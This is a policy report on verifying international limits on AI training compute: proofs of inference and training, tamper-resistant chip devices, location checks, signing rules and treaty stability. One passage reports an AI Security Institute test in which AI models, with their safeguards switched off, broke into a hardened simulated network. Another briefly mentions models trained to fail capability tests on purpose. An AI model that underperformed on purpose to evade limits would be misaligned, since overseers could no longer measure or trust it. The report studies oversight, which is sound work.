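Researchers have made rapid progress on proofs of inference. In 2024, the system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter model, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a proving time of 388 seconds and a proof size of 183 kB. FlashProve, which Anthropic and academic collaborators released in November 2026, can prove inference for a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements".

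| System | What it proves | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass of a language model | 7 billion | 388 s | 183 kB |
| FlashProve (2026) | The next token for each of 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 400.7 billion | 223 s for all 24 | 18.8 MB per prompt |
| Sable (2026) | A sequence of 4,096 tokens, without zero knowledge | 32.5 billion | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB |
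| Kaizen (2024) | One training step of an image model | 10.1 million | 882 s | 1.63 MB |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | One evaluation of a finished model | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s | 17–20 MiB |

Training is harder to prove because every step also runs a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. Kaizen takes almost 15 minutes to prove one step for a model about 40,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from 2024. VeriLoRA, published in 2026, proves a step for a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds, but only for fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

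The zkLLMPoT figures look better because the system proves only a finished model's score on test data, which an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. Liang and colleagues added up timings for the separate parts of one such evaluation. The proof could support a claim about the model's abilities, but it doesn't show how much compute went into training.

A complete proof of a frontier training run is still far from practical. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71–93 times the time a server normally takes to process the same prompts. If proving training took only 80 times as much compute as the training itself, which is an optimistic assumption, the run of 10^26 FLOP that would occupy 5,800 GPUs for a year would need another 460,000 GPUs for a year to produce the proof. In 2025, Baker and colleagues reported a much higher overhead for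 training, about 500,000 times.

### Proving only a sample of the steps

A developer might not have to prove every training step. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose that the developer publish hashes of the model's design, data and starting weights before training, and of intermediate results at every step. A separate device would hash the traffic between servers. An auditor would pick steps at random, and the developer would rerun them on its own GPUs and prove in zero knowledge that sampled results match the published hashes and follow from the declared procedure. If 1% of the entries in a result were wrong, the probability that a sample of 4,605 entries would miss all of them would be about 10^-20.

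To enforce a compute limit, each proof would also update a public counter:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + the FLOP in step t

The proof is valid only if F(t) stays at or below the agreed maximum. The verifier therefore sees the running total, which the flexHEG statement "below L" would not reveal. The design would check the chip's own rounding, so the developer could train in its usual number format.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model. Most of the increase comes from making the chips produce exactly the same result on every rerun. They expect a proof of concept within about 36 months.

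These are estimates for a system that nobody has built. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, traffic between GPUs inside a server, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Many leading developers depend on all three. The riskiest open problem listed in the paper is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters. According to the paper, nobody has demonstrated this. Kaizen's result with 10.1 million parameters seems to contradict that claim, unless it refers only to proofs that reproduce the chip's exact rounding.

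### What the verifier has to trust

More efficient proofs would still not show that a state had done no other training, because it could prove every step of one run and never mention another. Proofs of inference have a similar weakness. Song notes that such a proof shows that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU did the work. A developer could therefore serve its users from undeclared chips, present the proofs as the work of its declared chips, and use the declared chips for a secret run.

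Petrie and Aarne liken flexHEG's automated checks to "a hardware-backed zero-knowledge proof", since in both cases the verifier learns whether the rule held and little else. But the verifier has to trust quite different things in each case. With a cryptographic proof, it can write its own checking program and run it on its own computers. It still has to trust that the mathematical assumptions hold, that the proved statement matches the treaty's rule, and that the software has no serious errors. FlashProve's developers had a computer check the mathematics of their protocol, but only tested the programs that implement it.

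With flexHEG, the verifier relies on the factory, the enclosure, the accuracy of each chip's count and the secrecy of each device's key. FlashProve and Sable don't depend on a secret that a prover could steal. But flexHEG adds far less overhead than a full proof and covers everything a monitored chip does, including work the owner would prefer not to declare.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a handful of companies control the designs of verification hardware, and that custom chips would take six to ten years to deploy. They accept that an open design such as flexHEG would resolve the first objection, but expect the international coordination it requires to lengthen the delay. Their own proposal also needs trusted hardware, either a network tap that the auditor owns and installs or, in a weaker version, a network card that the verifier trusts to attest to its own software. A tap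 that only copies and hashes traffic is at least simpler to inspect than a device that must interpret and count a chip's work.

The two methods could be combined. Each guarantee processor could sign its own chip's total, and the owner could then prove in zero knowledge that the compute left after subtracting the receipts from the signed totals is too small for a forbidden run. The proof would cover about a million signatures and some addition, which is far less computation than the 10^26 operations of training. No single device would need to collect the whole fleet's figures. The verifier would still need to know that the list of chips was complete.

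## Trade-offs in designing an international agreement

A state would have to tell its rival where its computing power is to give a verifier a complete list of chips. How many chips to cover is therefore a political choice as well as a technical one. Aarne and Petrie combine it with the choice of whether the devices should only report what their owners have done or also block what the rules forbid.

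### Covering some chips or nearly all of them

States could start with the data centres that train the most powerful models. This would require relatively few devices and could begin without a worldwide register, but a device in one data centre provides no evidence about any other. If devices were very scarce, Aarne and Petrie would use them only to test finished models, so that other states could at least trust the test results.

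Observers could partly fill this gap by checking that every publicly available model matches a verified training run. A company that trained a larger model in secret could not release it without exposing the run, and few companies would pay for a model they could never sell. This reasoning is weaker for governments, because a state that wants a model for its military or for further AI research has no need to release it.

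Comprehensive deployment would put the device on all new AI chips for data centres, probably with an exemption for consumer graphics cards. It would also require a register and random inspections, which would give a rival information of their own:

| What states would register | What inspectors would check | What a rival would probably learn |
|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG devices | The registered owner still has them, and nobody has tampered with them | Who owns how many, and where |
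| Older AI chips without the device | Nobody has built them into a large unregistered cluster | The size of the older fleet |
| Data centres | They contain no unregistered clusters | Locations and capacity |
| Chip factories | They make no unregistered AI chips | Production capacity |
| Chipmaking equipment | It is still on its registered production line | Which factories could expand |

Inspectors would see no weights, code or training data, but a list of data centres could be used to choose targets for an attack. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can refuse inspections because they would reveal this kind of information. Simpler verification methods could expose more. For example, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work beside a laboratory's staff, question them and have physical access to research projects.

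In Dalrymple's original concept, authorities would not know who owned a device. Each device would apply the agreed rules by itself, and a permanent layer of firmware would reject any update that made the device report to anyone. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that this was probably infeasible for at least the first versions. A chip cannot check every rule alone, so owners have to share some information. Complete trust in the hardware would not be justified before it had been widely used, so inspectors have to check for tampering, which requires knowing where the devices are. Engineers would also have to define "reporting" precisely enough for the firmware to recognise every disguised form of it.

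### Location checks and older chips

Location checks could reduce the number of inspections. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip and times the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 2 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. GPS is less suitable because its signals are too weak to pass through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

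The location check need not reveal much. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip itself could time its exchange with the landmark, without giving its identity, and then sign only a statement that it is in a permitted area.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a research centre at Georgetown University, assessed location checks as a tool against smuggling. It recommends a central system of timed messages, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. A co-author told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections alone never found more diverted chips per dollar. CSET also warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that policymakers have largely overlooked. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), they are accurate to about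 20 miles at best and cannot show who is using a chip. A treaty verifier might therefore notice that a chip had left the country but miss its move to a secret building in the same city.

The timing also doesn't show where the chip is if another device can sign the reply. An owner who extracted a chip's key could leave a small device with that key in the permitted place and take the chip elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognising each GPU by its physical characteristics instead. The method identified up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small-scale tests.

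Existing chips are a harder problem. Aarne and Petrie expect that a census could reach very high coverage "relatively easily", because a few large companies own most of the chips and keep export records. Smuggled chips are the exception. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces some of the routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

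China could declare these chips under an agreement, but the United States could not check the declaration against sales records, because those records show the chips somewhere else. Suppose China left out 5% of the 450,000 chips, or 22,500, and each sustained 2 × 10^14 operations per second, less than half the rate Asad and Grunseid measured on a B200. If their owner could connect them in one cluster, they would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about eight and a half months, which would break the limit.

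### Reporting violations or blocking them

A state can leave a verification-based agreement immediately by ceasing to report. Other states would notice and could stop reporting too. A ruleset-based agreement would bind the state until it had made new chips without the device, and Aarne and Petrie point out that no country can yet produce frontier chips entirely on its own.

The delay would matter most to a state that is militarily strong but falling behind in AI. Without a lasting guarantee, that state might be tempted to use its military advantage before losing it.

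Verification also leaves what Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem", in which a government reports some chips as lost and moves them to a secret data centre. One answer is an operating licence, a signed permission that each chip needs to keep working. The issuer must renew it regularly. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because an owner could block a signal to stop but could not forge a new licence. If a chip had really been lost, its government could agree to let the licence expire.

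### Who signs the updates

A ruleset needs updates, if only to fix errors. In the basic arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, every approver, probably a major state or bloc, must sign each change to the rules. Each version expires after a set period, such as three months, and any chip without a newer version then locks. Expiry prevents owners from continuing to use older, looser rules, but it also means that one state could stop all the chips by refusing to sign anything. If that state had secretly freed its own chips from these rules, only its rivals' chips would stop.

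To prevent this, some smaller number of approvers could extend the life of the current version. But suppose all the approvers sign a stricter version, and a few of them then secretly extend the old one for their own data centres. If an extension takes k signatures out of n, any k approvers can do this, while n − k + 1 can block an extension and halt every chip. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so making one abuse harder makes the other easier. With three approvers:

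| Signatures needed for an extension | States needed to halt all chips | States needed to extend old rules in secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

Chips could reveal secret extensions by attesting to the version they run, but an owner could avoid this by claiming to have lost the chips. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and does not sign conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

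Voting is an alternative to unanimous approval. If a change needs k of n votes, a state needs n − k + 1 votes to block it alone, not n − k as Aarne and Petrie write. For example, if a change needs seven votes out of ten, a state with three votes can't block it, because the other seven are enough to pass it. Major states would probably insist on having enough votes to block changes, since a majority could otherwise write rules that slowed only those states' chips.

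An expired chip could also fall back on a small set of permanently permitted tasks, such as running approved models, instead of locking. Anyone threatening to let chips expire would then have less leverage. But the fallback protects owners only if it is hard to change, so a loophole in it could be permanent.

### How likely is a secret flaw?

Aarne and Petrie worry most about a software flaw that lets one state remove the restrictions on large numbers of its chips at once, while other states' chips remain restricted. To do the same by opening enclosures one at a time would be far slower.

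Finding such flaws is becoming cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no planted way in, and both models did original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. However, the network had no active defenders, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

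A guarantee processor should be harder to break than a company network because its design is small and checkable, but a state would also put much more effort into breaking it. A million attempts with AI models, at $168 each, would cost $168 million, about the price of 5,600 H100s on Baker and colleagues' figures. Defenders can run the same models on the public design before anyone relies on it, but they have to find every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. If the attacking state is also an approver, it can refuse to sign the repair. It seems prudent to assume that some state will find a serious flaw during an agreement's life.

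If a state exploits a flaw in its chips to cheat, a verification-based agreement limits the damage once the other side finds out, because that side's chips were never locked and it can respond immediately. Until then, the agreement offers little protection, since the same flaw could let the cheating state sign false reports.

### When keeping the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rivals to ask whether either would break an agreement. Cooperation is worth 1 to each side. If one side defects, a race follows, which ends in a catastrophe with probability d. If there is no catastrophe, the side that defected first wins with probability p. Winning is worth U, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. The expected value of defecting is therefore U(1 − d)p, and cooperation holds if

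U(1 − d)p < 1

With U = 1.5 and d = 0.1, cooperation holds as long as p is below 0.74. Fast detection helps by shortening the first defector's head start, which lowers p. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation (U = 2), p must stay below 0.56, so cooperation holds only if the head start is small.

Aarne and Petrie also state that cooperation is stable whatever p is, provided that d is greater than 1/U. This is a mistake. To deter even a state that is certain to win any race that avoids catastrophe (p = 1), U(1 − d) must be below 1, which means that

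d > 1 − 1/U

If U = 4 and d = 0.3, the agreement meets the printed condition for stability, because 0.3 is greater than 1/4. But a state with an even chance of winning would expect 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4 from defecting, which is more than the 1 it gets from cooperating. With U = 4, d would have to exceed 0.75 for the agreement to be stable. The printed and correct conditions agree only at U = 2. Above that, an unstable agreement can meet the printed condition, and these are the cases in which winning is most tempting. The mistake does not affect the limits of 0.74 and 0.56.

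The model also treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing is worth s, the condition becomes

(1 − d)[pU + (1 − p)s] < 1

With s = 0.3, the limit on p falls from 0.74 to 0.68 in the first example. In the second example, it falls from 0.56 to 0.48, so a state would defect even if it gained no head start.

A state that is ahead may not want to join. With U = 1.5 and d = 0.1, a leader with an 80% chance of winning expects 1.08 from racing, so its rival would have to offer concessions that raised the agreement's value to the leader by at least 8%. The leader would also prefer to promise only that its AI will not threaten other states' security, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Lagging states would prefer limits that preserve the balance of power. Aarne and Petrie consider those limits easier to verify but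 think the leader would have to give up a great deal to accept them.

In the model, a one-sided flaw in a ruleset raises p, the defector's chance of winning. If p rose to 0.9, defecting would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.2. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect a verification-based agreement to be more stable, because the other side can respond quickly and keep p near 0.5. However, both sides would still have many unrestricted chips under such an agreement, so a collapse could start a very fast race. Their preference is reasonable if detection takes days, but much less so if a secret run could last for months.

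### A limit that loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed every model trained below that level.

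Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms also help large training runs, so whoever has the most compute will probably stay ahead. They can then use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones held by malicious actors. An agreement would then only have to govern the most advanced models at any given time.

This resolves the worry about terrorists or small states catching up, but it doesn't justify a fixed limit on the leading states. Such a limit stops them from using their extra compute in a single training run, while models trained below the limit keep improving. To hold capabilities steady until safety research catches up, an agreement has to lower the limit as algorithms improve.

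A compute limit becomes harder to verify if it falls over time. If it fell sixfold a year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would drop to about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP after two years. In a fleet of a million chips, verifiers could at first leave the work of about 3,200 chips unaccounted for without allowing a hidden run to reach the limit within a year. Two years later, they could leave the work of only about 90 chips unaccounted for.

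States could instead cap the total compute in data centres. Aarne and Petrie note that this would need only supply-chain tracking. Kaplan's view that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research somewhat supports this option. A cap on measured capabilities would be more direct, but it would need tests that a developer could not train its model to fail on purpose.

### The danger of abuse

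The same technology could give governments a powerful way to control their citizens and each other. Aarne and Petrie propose limiting enforcement to specialised AI chips and requiring several states to approve any rule. They argue that verification adds little to what governments can already do, since determined states can monitor their citizens without it. They also argue that a chip owner always knows what it is proving and can refuse.

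The right to refuse gives little protection if a government can punish the refusal. Approval by several states protects each of them from the others, but it doesn't protect a company or a dissident from rules that all the governments support. A list of permanently permitted computations would protect individuals better, if engineers could make it work.

Licences involve a similar trade-off. If a licence from any one major state is enough for chips to run, no single government can shut down a user. But one friendly government can also keep a dangerous user's chips running, even if all the others object.

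### Where governments and companies stand

Chinese officials and Nvidia have objected to remote control of chips, which an expiry lock closely resembles. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the Chinese cyber regulator as saying that US experts had revealed "location tracking" and a remote shutdown function in Nvidia's chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The fund supports the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on advanced chips. The bill includes a provision that it may not be interpreted as requiring a kill switch.

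Nvidia has shifted its position more on location tracking. In March 2026 its industry association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs to use its location tool, but it gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Customers would use it to prove their compliance to US regulators, so it is unlikely to reassure China.

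AI talks between the US and Chinese governments have barely begun. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an AI dialogue that came out of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had issued no matching statement when the article appeared. In September 2026, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* that Chinese experts saw both sides of the American debate about slowing AI as attempts to contain China.

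The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Hardware verification could be used for the independent checks if states agreed on claims precise enough for a chip to test.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn policy goals into claims that the United States and China could each check. They consider verification through oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, and find that some of the available mechanisms are more mature than others. They expect that reaching an agreement acceptable to both countries will require more research and testing, as well as talks with public authorities and industry.
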